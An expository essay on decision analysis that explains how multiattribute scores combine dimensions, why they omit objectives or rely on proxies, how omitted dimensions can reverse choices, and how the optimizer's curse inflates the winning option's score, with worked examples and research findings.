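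The additive form is right when k1, k2 and so on add up to 1. With two dimensions, this means being indifferent between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of the best result on both dimensions or the worst on both, so its expected utility is 0.5. The second gives the best result on one dimension and the worst on the other, with an even chance of each dimension getting the best, so its expected utility is 0.5 × (k1 + k2). Someone with additive preferences is indifferent because both gambles offer an even chance of the best result on each dimension.

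Suppose k1 is 0.4 and k2 is 0.3. Then k is 2.5, and the multiplicative form simplifies to

U = 0.4 × u1 + 0.3 × u2 + 0.3 × u1 × u2

The last term is a bonus for doing well on both dimensions. This decision maker prefers the all-or-nothing gamble, by 0.5 to 0.35. If k1 and k2 are instead 0.8 and 0.7, the last term becomes −0.5 × u1 × u2, and the decision maker prefers the gamble that guarantees one good result, by 0.75 to 0.5. These values might suit a hospital with two backup generators, since one working generator is nearly as good as two.

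The independence conditions can fail in ordinary cases. In Abbas's example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the value of more peanut butter depends on the amount of jelly. He also criticizes simple weighted sums because they fix the rate at which one thing can make up for another. The money needed to compensate someone for losing some of their air supply depends on how much air they have left.

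The theory has nevertheless worked reasonably well in practice. Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and who had to balance the risk of running short against that of wasting blood that passed its legal limit of 21 days. He checked that her preferences met the conditions and found that the resulting function represented her preferences fairly well. He argues that the two forms may be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold exactly. But *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making* reports that managers in an earlier experiment avoided risk when they stood to gain and sought it when they stood to lose, a pattern that fits neither form.

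### Multiplying ratings

Analysts sometimes skip these steps and multiply ratings, as in some assessments of harm from AI systems. This needs a different justification from multiplying probabilities, even though the two look similar.

The chain rule for probabilities holds regardless of what anyone values. If 60% of drugs pass one trial and 40% of those pass the next, then 24% pass both. Suppose instead that a drug scores 0.6 for its benefit to patients and 0.4 for its earnings. These scores aren't shares of anything, so their product, 0.24, is a valid measure of the drug's worth only if the company's preferences happen to combine benefit and earnings by multiplication.

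With two dimensions, the multiplicative form is

U = k1 × u1 + k2 × u2 + (1 − k1 − k2) × u1 × u2

This becomes the pure product u1 × u2 only if k1 and k2 are both zero, which means that the best possible result on one dimension is worth nothing while the other is at its worst. The same holds with more dimensions. A drug's safety and effectiveness might meet this condition, since a drug is useless if it does nothing or kills the patient. Earnings and patient benefit don't meet it for a company that cares about patients. If a drug earned the minimum, the product would be zero whether the drug cured thousands of people or nobody.

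Even when this condition holds, multiplying separate ratings also requires utility independence. Abbas describes a cancer patient whose preferences violate it. The worst level of either health or consumption would make an outcome as bad as possible for him, but his attitude to gambles on health depends on how much he can consume. The correct formula multiplies the utility of his consumption by the utility of his health given that consumption, much as the chain rule of probability multiplies by a conditional probability. With consumption at a tenth of its maximum and quality of life at half, his utility is about 0.078, whereas multiplying the two separate utilities gives about 0.060.

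Like the multiplied score, a product of ratings depends on where each scale starts. On a scale of 1 to 10, an option rated 2 and 9 has a product of 18, which beats the 16 of a second option rated 4 and 4. On a scale of 0 to 9, the same judgments become 1 and 8 for the first option and 3 and 3 for the second. The products are then 8 and 9, so the second option ranks higher. Adding the ratings would give the same order on both scales.

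Multiplying measurements sometimes makes sense. For example, the number of patients times the healthy years each one gains is the total number of healthy years gained. Both quantities have a true zero, and if either is zero, there is no benefit.

### What people leave off their own lists

None of these formulas can include a dimension that nobody mentioned. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list what matters to them in a decision. They asked 84 MBA students to imagine that they hadn't yet chosen a business school, and to write down every objective relevant to the choice. The students then saw a list of 28 objectives, such as location and the availability of electives. They checked the ones that mattered to them, marked which of these matched something they had written, and ranked their top ten.

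The 62 students who completed the task correctly recognized an average of 7.6 relevant objectives that they had not listed, compared with 6.0 that they had. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of their own five most important objectives, and 10% had left out the most important one.

The students might have ranked their own ideas higher because they remembered coming up with them, or ranked the ideas they had missed higher because they noticed how many there were. Bond and colleagues therefore repeated the study with executive MBA students and waited a week before asking for the rankings. This time 79% had missed at least one of their top five ideas, and 35% had missed the most important one.

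Their third study was about a decision the participants still had to make. MBA students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with encouragement to consult other people and a reminder partway through. They still missed about half of the objectives they later called relevant. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, and those they had listed at 7.4. An irrelevant objective, included as an attention check, got 2.9.

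| | Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives listed unaided | Relevant objectives recognized later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Business school, already chosen | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Study 2 | Business school, already chosen | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Study 3 | Internship, not yet chosen | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues found similar gaps at a real company. Seagate Technology, a disk drive maker, had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one business. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked them about groups they might have overlooked, such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterward. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had named only 14, or 36%. Only one executive had named a specific objective for society, although Keeney had raised the topic. The executives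 agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted.

The company case is weaker evidence than the studies, because the executives agreed to the list as a group and each may not have cared about everything on it. The studies are limited too, since all the participants were MBA students and they may have checked extra boxes to look thorough. Bond and colleagues think this unlikely, because the answers were anonymous and the students rated many of the missed objectives as important. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result either. In the first study, students who listed few objectives didn't later recognize more than other students did.

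The number of separate dimensions the students missed is less certain. Bond and colleagues didn't separate objectives that people value in themselves from those that are only a means to something else. The internship list, for example, included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and many people want a better resume only because it helps them get job offers. Counting both probably exaggerates the number of missing dimensions. But students were generous when matching their own objectives to the master list. One matched a wish for multicultural coworkers to the chance to meet senior managers. This generosity made their lists look more complete than they were.

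Bond and colleagues show that asking a decision maker "What matters to you?" is a poor way to decide which terms a score should have. They offer no direct evidence that omitting objectives led to worse decisions, and leaving out an objective does no harm if the options barely differ on it.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about. Challenging people to do better also helped if they were warned that important objectives were missing. Asking several people separately and combining their lists may also help, as the company case suggests.

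### Measures that stand in for something else

A dimension on the list can still enter the score only through a proxy, an indirect measure of what the decision maker cares about. A city that wants to prevent illness from air pollution may measure emissions because it can't easily count the illnesses pollution causes.

Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, tested how well people weigh a proxy for an outcome they care about. Participants judged pollution policies described by their cost and the illness that would remain, and then policies described by their cost and emissions. Someone who cares about emissions only because they cause illness should weight them according to the number of illnesses they cause. Nearly all participants gave emissions too much weight. In a simulated policy decision, this error substantially reduced expected utility.

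The best explanation was that people set the weights by how important health and money seemed in general, without working out how much of one they would trade for the other. Suppose a city would pay $10,000 to prevent one case of illness, and the strictest emissions policy would prevent 1,000 cases, a health benefit worth $10 million. If the costs of the policies span $40 million, an official who feels that health and money matter equally might give equal weight to the range of costs and the range of cases prevented. The official would then be willing to pay $40 million to prevent the same 1,000 cases, four times what the health benefit is worth.

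Replacing a missing term with an easily measured proxy may therefore turn a weight of zero into one that is much too high. To avoid this, analysts can estimate how the proxy affects the real objective and apply the decision maker's values to that objective. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a method of this kind for people who start with a ready-made list of measures. They identify their objectives, predict how each option will perform on them, and judge the options by those predictions.

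### Values without a common unit

So far the discussion has assumed that someone could state a fair trade-off between money and health if they thought hard enough. Some philosophers deny this, and their objection applies to any single score that covers both. In outline, the objection is:

1. A single score needs a common unit for everything it covers.
2. Some values have no common unit.
3. So a single score can't accurately measure options that involve those values.

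Those who defend the second premise often appeal to values such as human life and friendship. Chang (2013) describes one of their arguments in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. If the same unit measured the value of a child and a beach vacation, losing the child should feel different from losing the vacation only in degree. But people's attitudes to the two differ in kind, which suggests that the values do too.

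The first premise is more doubtful. Chang calls values "incommensurable" when they lack a common unit and options "incomparable" when they can't be ranked, and she points out that incommensurable values don't imply incomparable options. A person can be sure that one option is better than another without being able to say by how many units. A ranking alone isn't enough to calculate an expected value because the size of the differences matters, as in the example of the walker with the umbrella. But multiattribute utility theory can derive those sizes from a person's preferences between gambles, so the person must be able to say which gambles they prefer, but health and money don't need to share a natural unit.

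The theory is in more trouble if some options are incomparable, because then the person may have no answer to give. The best-known argument that this happens is the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinetist:

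1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

If the original careers were equally good, even a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. By premise 3 it doesn't, so the careers aren't equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better. But of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so giving each career a single score would misrepresent how they compare.

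Few people would reject premise 2, but the other two are open to dispute. One career may be better even if the person choosing can't tell which, and someone unsure which of two jobs is better may well remain unsure after a small raise. Or it may be indeterminate which is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The philosopher John Broome defends a view of this kind. In either case, the options would only seem incomparable, because of limited knowledge or vague language.

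Chang has a different reply. She accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, but says that they may be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the bad one up to Michelangelo. It would be odd if Mozart were comparable with one sculptor in the series but not with the next, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. If she is right, the two careers can be compared, but not by giving each a single score, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

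### The choice still has to be made

A company that refuses to put a price on a healthy year must still pick a drug, and its choice will imply a limit on that price. Keeney notes that once the clearly inferior options are gone, getting more of one thing means accepting less of another. Suppose Drug M's expected earnings were $118 million and Drug N's were $100 million. A company that chose Drug M would give up 1,800 healthy years for an extra $18 million, which would value a healthy year at $10,000 at most. Choosing Drug N would value it at $10,000 or more.

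A single choice reveals at most a limit, though. If the drugs are incomparable or on a par, the company might reasonably choose either, so its choice doesn't show that it values one more. People's stated preferences also depend on how they are asked. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) call this a disturbing but important finding of social science in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, where they compare how well people express known values by choosing, rating and matching. And some refusals reject the comparison itself rather than the price. Raz imagines someone who is indignant at being offered money to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks that kind of relationship partly depends on refusing to compare companionship with money.

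The reply is more convincing when someone makes many similar choices. Suppose the company turns down a project that would add healthy years at $10,000 each and funds another that adds them at $50,000 each. If the projects are alike in other ways, it could have moved the money and gained five times as many healthy years. Philosophers raise a similar worry about careers. Someone who treats the legal and musical careers as incomparable could switch from music to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a slightly worse musical one. Each switch seems permissible, but the person ends up with a worse musical career than the one they started with. Broome answers that people should stick to a choice unless they are willing to disown it. A company can get much the same effect by using the same rate of exchange across projects.

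That rate doesn't have to be the true worth of a year of life. Chang notes that Aristotle, who denied that money could measure everything, suggested that a conventional unit might still be good enough for practical purposes. A company can adopt $50,000 per healthy year as a working rule, publish it, and change it if the results seem wrong. If it leaves health out because no price seems defensible, it sets the price of health in its score at zero.

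## When a missing dimension changes the choice

Leaving out a dimension does harm only if it changes the decision. If Drug N were expected to earn more money and add more healthy years than Drug M, a company whose score counted only money would still choose the right drug.

### The reversal condition

Let S be an option's score and O its expected result on the omitted dimension, with higher numbers better for both. Let the weight w be the number of score points that one unit of O is worth to the decision maker. If the contributions of S and O add together, the option's true value is S + w × O.

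Suppose the score puts A ahead of B. B is really the better option if its S + w × O is greater than A's. Rearranging gives the condition for a reversal:

w × (O of B − O of A) > S of A − S of B

B's advantage on the omitted dimension, converted into points, has to be greater than A's lead.

Project A scores 27 and Project B scores 25.2, so A leads by 1.8 points. Including the possible exposure of customers' medical records, a harm valued at 10 with a probability of 0.27, lowers A's expected value by 2.7 and puts B ahead. If the decision maker valued the harm at 6, it would lower A's expected value by only 1.62, and A would still be the right choice.

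Leaving out a dimension doesn't always change the choice, even when a firm cares a great deal about it. If two projects put privacy at equal risk, the privacy weight w multiplies a difference of zero, however large w is. But if the risks differ and the projects' scores are close, leaving out privacy can lead even a firm that cares little about it to choose the wrong project.

The firm doesn't need an exact value for w either. The two options tie when w equals A's lead divided by B's advantage on the omitted dimension. When Drug M led Drug N by $1 million, that weight was about $556 per healthy year. Most health officials would be sure a healthy year is worth more than that, even if they disagreed about how much more.

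With more than two options, the condition produces a shortlist. Suppose five projects score 27, 25.2, 22, 15 and 9, and the omitted dimension could change the gap between any two by at most 6 points. The last two projects can't be the best, because each trails the leader by more than 6. Any of the other three could be, so those three are worth examining on the omitted dimension.

If the omitted dimension multiplies the score instead of adding to it, as safety might for a drug, the choice depends on the ratio between the projects' scores rather than the difference. Project B overtakes Project A when its result on the omitted dimension is more than about 7% higher than A's (27 / 25.2 ≈ 1.07).

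### Effects that every option shares

Suppose both projects would also pollute a river, which lowers the value of each to the decision maker by 8 whether or not the project succeeds. Project A is then worth 19 and Project B 17.2. A still leads by 1.8, so the scores rank the projects correctly. But a firm with a pass mark of 20 should reject both, and it will accept both if it relies on the scores of 27 and 25.2.

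A cost that all projects share equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can change which ones pass a threshold. Project A clears the pass mark by 7 and Project B by 5.2, so counting an omitted cost of 6 for each would make B fail but not A. Omitting a benefit can cause the firm to reject a project that should pass, such as one that scores 15 before counting a health benefit worth 8.

If the omitted cost is about the same for every project, the firm can correct for it by raising the pass mark from 20 to 28. If the cost varies, no single pass mark will work, and the firm has to estimate the cost project by project.

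### How often the score picks the wrong option

When a firm uses the same score for many choices, how often an omission misleads it depends partly on the correlation between the score and the omitted dimension. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Here it is positive if options with high scores also tend to do well on the omitted dimension, and negative if they tend to do badly on it.

For two options drawn at random, let D be the difference between their scores and E the difference between their results on the omitted dimension. Assume that D and E are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. Assume also that both average zero and have the same spread, and that w is 1. The difference in true value is then D + E, and the higher-scoring option is the wrong choice when D and D + E have opposite signs.

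Let ρ be the correlation between D and E, and measure both in units that give each a variance of 1. The variance of D + E is then 2 + 2ρ, and its covariance with D is 1 + ρ. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the difference in score and the difference in true value:

r = (1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

A little geometry turns r into a chance of error. Take two independent normal quantities, X and Y, with the same spread. If X stands for the difference in score, then rX + √(1 − r²) × Y has the right correlation with it to stand for the difference in true value, up to a change of units. Plot X and Y as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. The difference in score changes sign along one line through the center, and the difference in true value changes sign along another. These lines enclose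 two opposite wedges in which the signs disagree, and each wedge has an angle of arccos(r), the angle whose cosine is r. Together they take up 2 × arccos(r) of a full turn of 2π, so

Chance of the wrong choice = arccos(r) / π

When ρ is 0.5, r is 0.87 and the angle is 30 degrees out of 180, so the score favors the wrong option one time in six. When ρ is 0, the angle is 45 degrees and the score favors the wrong option one time in four. When ρ is −0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the score favors the wrong option one time in three.

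The same method gives the effect of leaving out several dimensions. If ten dimensions matter equally and are uncorrelated, a score that omits one has r = √0.9 and leads to the wrong choice about one time in ten. A score that omits five has r = √0.5 and leads to the wrong choice one time in four. Students in the studies by Bond and colleagues failed to list roughly half of the relevant objectives.

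So far we have assumed that the omitted dimension counts as much as the score. To vary its importance, let k be the spread of w × E divided by the spread of D. Then r = (1 + kρ) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ), and the chance of the wrong choice is as follows.

| Importance of the omitted dimension (k) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 15% | 17% | 12% |
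| 1 | 17% | 25% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 | 23% | 35% | 50% | 74% |

The correlation between the score and the omitted dimension hardly matters when that dimension has little weight. But if the dimension has twice the weight of everything in the score and is strongly negatively correlated with it, choosing by score is worse than choosing at random, because higher-scoring options tend to be worse overall.

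### Why good things tend to conflict

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that the dimensions of a hard choice are usually negatively correlated. One reason is that people generally have to give up some of one good thing to get more of another. A commuter may want to save both money and time, for example, but the cheap ways to travel are often slow.

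The other reason is that people can quickly discard dominated options, meaning those that are worse than some other option on at least one dimension and better on none. For example, college grades and test scores are positively correlated among applicants to graduate school, and an admissions committee can easily choose between an applicant who is high on both and one who is low on both. The hard comparisons are between applicants with better grades and applicants with better test scores, and among those applicants the correlation is negative.

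McClelland estimated how negative the correlation between two dimensions is likely to be by simulating 5,000 options along each of several curves representing different trade-offs. Even with a very weak trade-off, where one option could reach 92% of the maximum on both dimensions, the correlation was −0.73. With a moderate trade-off, it was −0.93. Correlations in real data were similar, such as −0.87 between the quality and affordability of eight cars, none of which dominated another.

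These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a dimension that nobody has noticed. A buyer who never thought about safety can't have ruled out the cars that are dominated once safety is counted, so some of them will still be on the list, making the correlation less negative. But the market may still have created a trade-off, since safety features cost money.

### What a wrong choice costs

A firm should care about the size of its mistakes as well as their number, since counting them treats small and large mistakes as equal. Value loss is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option that the score selects. If Project A's exposure of medical records does harm worth 10, A is worth 24.3 and B 25.2, so choosing A causes a value loss of 0.9. If the harm is worth 200, A is worth 27 − 54 = −27, and choosing it causes a value loss of 52.2.

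Omitting a dimension is most likely to change the choice when the options are close in true value, and the wrong choice is then only slightly worse. The table below shows this for pairs of random options. It assumes that the omitted dimension counts as much as the score and that the differences between options on each have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance of the wrong choice | Average loss when wrong | Average loss over all choices |
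|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 25% | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| −0.5 | 33% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.9 | 43% | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The score is wrong most often at a correlation of −0.9, but its average loss is smaller there than at zero. At −0.9, an option that does well on one dimension does almost equally badly on the other, so most options have similar true values and it matters less which one the firm picks. The average loss is greatest at −0.5.

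A bad score can also be much better than none. With a correlation of zero, choosing by coin toss would lose 5.6 points on average, while choosing by the score loses 1.7. The score captures about 71% of the benefit of a perfect choice over a random one, although it leaves out half of what matters. In this model, that percentage always equals r.

These averages don't limit the loss from any single choice. Very large differences are rare under a bell curve, but they may not be rare in practice. A factory that saves money by storing its chemicals unsafely could differ from its competitors by far more on safety than any of them differ on cost. Still, because the selected option has the highest score, it can't fall short of the best option by more than w times the difference between them on the omitted dimension. If the decision maker is confident that the omitted dimension could never separate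 two options by more than 6 points of value, the loss can't exceed 6 points.

### Studies of missing objectives

The formulas rest on simple assumptions, but real options don't come from a bell curve. In *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Kusumastuti and John (2024) examined models from actual applications in fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management. They rebuilt the models with only some of the original objectives, compared the top choice and rank order with those of the full model, and calculated the value loss.

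The harm from missing objectives varied widely, depending mainly on three factors. The first was the strength and direction of the correlations between dimensions. The second was how closely the options competed and how widely they were spread out, which correspond to the lead and the differences in the reversal condition. The third was how unevenly the weight was divided among objectives. If a few objectives carry most of the weight, losing one of them can be disastrous, while losing one of the others may make no difference.

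This is better evidence than an invented example because the options and weights came from real analyses. But Kusumastuti and John used the original lists of objectives as their standard of comparison. If the original analysts had also overlooked an objective, it would appear in neither model, so the comparison couldn't measure the loss from leaving it out.

The question goes back at least to 1987, when the decision analyst Hutton Barron published an article on how missing attributes influence the selection of the best option. *Limits and extensions of equal weights in additive multiattribute models* (Barron, 1988) covers the related subject of scores that weight every dimension equally.

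Researchers can simulate a decision maker with known values, hide some of those values from the score, and see how well the score does. Stewart (1996) simulated choices between options where none dominated another, the case that worried McClelland. The score omitted some criteria, mixed others together and relied on inconsistent answers. It still recovered the ideal ranking well, as long as these faults were moderate and the analyst carefully modeled how the value of further improvement changes as performance rises. The results may be more sensitive to the questions analysts ask, because the questions can shift the point from which people judge gains and losses.

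*Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (Fry and colleagues, 1996) simulated decisions in which the analyst's questions left out relevant dimensions and the answers contained errors. The method of questioning affected how well the resulting models predicted preferences. One possible reason is that people let a listed dimension stand in for a missing one. A car buyer comparing whole cars may give extra weight to size because large cars seem safer. If asked only how much size matters in itself, the same buyer would give it less weight, and the model would not account for safety at all.

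In *Assessing the impact of criteria removal on Multi-Criteria Decision-Making stability*, Więckowski, Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun (2025) used a much larger simulation to measure what happens when the least important criterion is missing. They generated 900,000 random problems, each with ten options and between 4 and 12 criteria. For each of four common scoring methods, they removed the criterion with the lowest weight, shared its weight among the others, and repeated this until the ranking changed or only two criteria were left.

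Removing one criterion changed the ranking in 76% to 80% of cases with four criteria, depending on the method, and in 32% to 37% with twelve. Even a swap between the ninth and tenth options counted as a change, so these percentages don't show how often the top choice would have changed. The changes were mostly small. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the new rankings averaged about 0.94 to 0.95 with four criteria and 0.97 to 0.98 with twelve. But the simulation understates the problem in one respect, because it removed the least important criterion, and people sometimes leave out more important ones. In the first study by Bond and colleagues, one student in ten left out the one that mattered most.

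### The case for simple scores

If a score can leave things out and still select good options, analysts may be spending too much effort on its details. The best-known argument of this kind is psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which defends scores that add up several measurements using weights that nobody has optimized. In the simplest version, the analyst puts each measurement on a common scale, makes sure higher numbers are better, and weights them all equally.

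Dawes compared such scores with the judgments of people who had seen the same information, and with regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past cases. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and what happened. The regression figures are for cases that weren't used to find the weights.

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
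| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat regression twice. Regression needs a lot of data, and Dawes suggests 15 or 20 cases for each measurement. The Illinois study had only 90 students for ten measurements, while the psychiatric study, where regression did best, had 861 patients for 11.

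Equal weights do well because small changes to the best set of weights barely change the results, an effect decision analysts call a flat maximum. Dawes points out that if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8, even though the weights are swapped. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats this as good news for people who build such models, because they can choose whichever is cheapest and easiest to use.

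Even with a correlation of 0.8, if the measurements are normally distributed, the two formulas disagree about which of two random options is better in about 20% of cases. Analysts can often do better with little extra work by asking people to rank the dimensions by importance. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, tested three formulas that turn such a ranking into weights, and all three were surprisingly good at finding the best option. The most accurate one averages all the sets of weights that agree with the ranking, which gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for three dimensions. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, found that estimates of how many times more important one dimension is than another sometimes led to better choices than rankings did, even when the estimates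 contained random errors.

### Where the argument for simple scores stops

The flat maximum protects a score whose weights are somewhat wrong, but omitting a dimension sets its weight to zero. In the tests Dawes describes, even randomly chosen weights did about as well as models of the judges' own policies, though every measurement stayed in the score and counted in the right direction. Dawes doesn't claim that a score can do without the right measurements. He thinks experts are good at choosing them but should leave the adding up to a formula. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did.

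It is harder to be confident that a list of values is complete than that a list of predictors is. If a forecaster leaves out something that predicts students' grades, the forecasts get worse, and comparing them with the actual grades can show this. But a company that leaves health out of its score for choosing drugs may find that all its earnings forecasts come true, and it has no record of "true value" to check the choice against.

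Dawes also notes that the results hold as long as the measurements aren't negatively correlated. When they are, changing the weights can change which option comes out best. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, applied three sets of weights to the Automobile Club of Southern California's ratings of 24 cars on 11 characteristics, including fuel economy, interior size and acceleration. Some of these conflicted, since a lighter car saves fuel but may be less comfortable, and different cars came out best under different weights.

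The club's list was also incomplete. It left out styling, which the club considered too subjective, and at first it left out cost, because the club wanted to find the best design without a tight budget. The club then considered cost separately by working out each car's price per point, but styling played no part in the comparison, however much drivers cared about it.

When dimensions conflict strongly, leaving one out can be better than giving it too much weight. McClelland calculated that, for two dimensions with a correlation of −0.93, a score using only the more important dimension agrees better with the true values than an equally weighted score if that dimension deserves more than 58% of the weight. Adding a dimension with an arbitrary weight therefore may not improve the score.

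A score that ranks options correctly can still be wrong about whether any one of them meets a threshold. It could correlate perfectly with true value and be 8 points too high for every option. Critics objected that Dawes judged scores by their correlation with outcomes and ignored the consequences of different mistakes, such as rejecting a good student or admitting a weak one. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, so it needs only a good ranking. This argument also applies to ranking AI models, but not to deciding whether a single option is acceptable.

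Dawes's main example of a public decision shows how much the choice of dimensions can matter. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their handgun ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping a person from shooting back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullets caused worse injuries. Each side argued for or against particular bullets, but the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. This produced three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each.

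The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three dimensions equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council accepted it.

The two risks were almost perfectly correlated because both depended on how far a bullet penetrated. Leaving one out would have done little harm as long as its weight was added to the other's. Without either risk, the score would have measured only stopping effectiveness and given the city no reason to prefer the safer of two equally effective bullets.

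### Testing whether a dimension could matter

A score that included everything anyone might care about would be unusable. In their 1976 book, Keeney and Raiffa suggest a test of importance, in which the analyst includes an objective if leaving it out could change the best course of action and can otherwise omit it.

The firm can use the reversal condition without measuring the missing objective precisely. Suppose someone suggests counting local jobs in the choice between Projects A and B. The firm thinks B would create at most 10 more jobs than A in expectation, and a job is worth at most 0.1 points. B's advantage on jobs is then at most 1 point, which is less than A's lead of 1.8, so the firm can leave jobs out of the ranking. If a job could be worth 0.3 points, B's advantage could be as much as 3 points, and the firm should estimate it properly. For a threshold decision, the firm would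 compare each project's total effect on jobs with that project's margin over the pass mark.

Several objectives that each fail the test can still change the choice together. If jobs, noise and traffic each favor Project B by 0.7 points, none would change the choice alone, but together they add 2.1 points and put B ahead. The firm should therefore add up the largest plausible effects of all the objectives it plans to leave out before it discards any.

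The test also can't account for an objective that nobody has mentioned, so the firm has to make a serious effort to list what matters before using it. The result holds only for the options the firm considered, which is a particular problem when people are searching hard for options with high scores. Suppose the firm finds a third project that scores 26.5 and could create 10 more jobs than Project A. At 0.1 points per job, those jobs would add 1 point, which is less than A's lead of 1.8 over Project B but enough to overturn its lead of 0.5 over the third project.

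## What happens when a high score becomes the target

People who choose by a score usually look for new options that score well and change existing ones to raise their scores. The search tends to pick out options whose scores are too high by chance, and the changes can take resources away from whatever the score omits. Better estimates help with the chance errors, but they don't prevent this loss of resources.

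### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose a firm scores ten equally good projects. Each score is the project's true value plus an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but because the projects are equally good, the highest score goes to the project with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54, so the winner is overrated by about that much on average.

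Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The average overestimate grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options to about 2 with 30 and about 2.5 with 100.

The curse doesn't harm the ranking here, because the ten projects are equally good. But it can ruin a threshold decision. Suppose each project is really worth 18, the errors have a standard deviation of 5, and the firm requires a score of 20. A single project has a 34% chance of passing by luck. If the firm scores all ten and considers only the one with the highest score, that project has a 98.5% chance of passing, and its score averages 25.7.

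Differences in the options' true values weaken the effect, because the highest score is then more likely to belong to the best option. Smith and Winkler simulated choices among three options with evenly spaced true values. The table gives results from their 2007 correction, with the gaps between true values and the overestimates in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
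|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported the overestimate for a gap of 1 as 0.22, which was too low because of a mistake in the simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly than that paper suggested.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the firm already knew about projects of that kind. Suppose the true values of such projects follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the errors in the scores have standard deviation e. Then

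Adjusted score = m + a × (score − m), where a = s² / (s² + e²)

The fraction a is close to 1 if the scores are accurate and close to 0 if they are mostly noise. If past projects were worth 15 on average, and s and e are both 5, then a is 0.5 and Project A's score of 27 shrinks to 21. The adjusted score is the average true value of projects that score 27. Picking the project with the highest adjusted score therefore doesn't lead to disappointment on average.

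If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinking them doesn't change their order and matters only for thresholds and budgets. But suppose Project A depends on an unfamiliar technology, so the error in its score has a standard deviation of 10. Its a is then 0.2, and its score shrinks to 17.4. Project B's score of 25.2, whose error has a standard deviation of 5, shrinks only to 20.1, so B is the better choice.

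m, s and e are hard to know. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the correction removes the bias only if the assumptions about the true values are right. A firm with many similar projects can estimate s from their scores. If the scores have a variance of 50 and the errors a variance of 25, the true values account for the other 25. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a shrinkage method at Meta that reduced bias more than existing methods, even when the data departed substantially from the method's assumptions.

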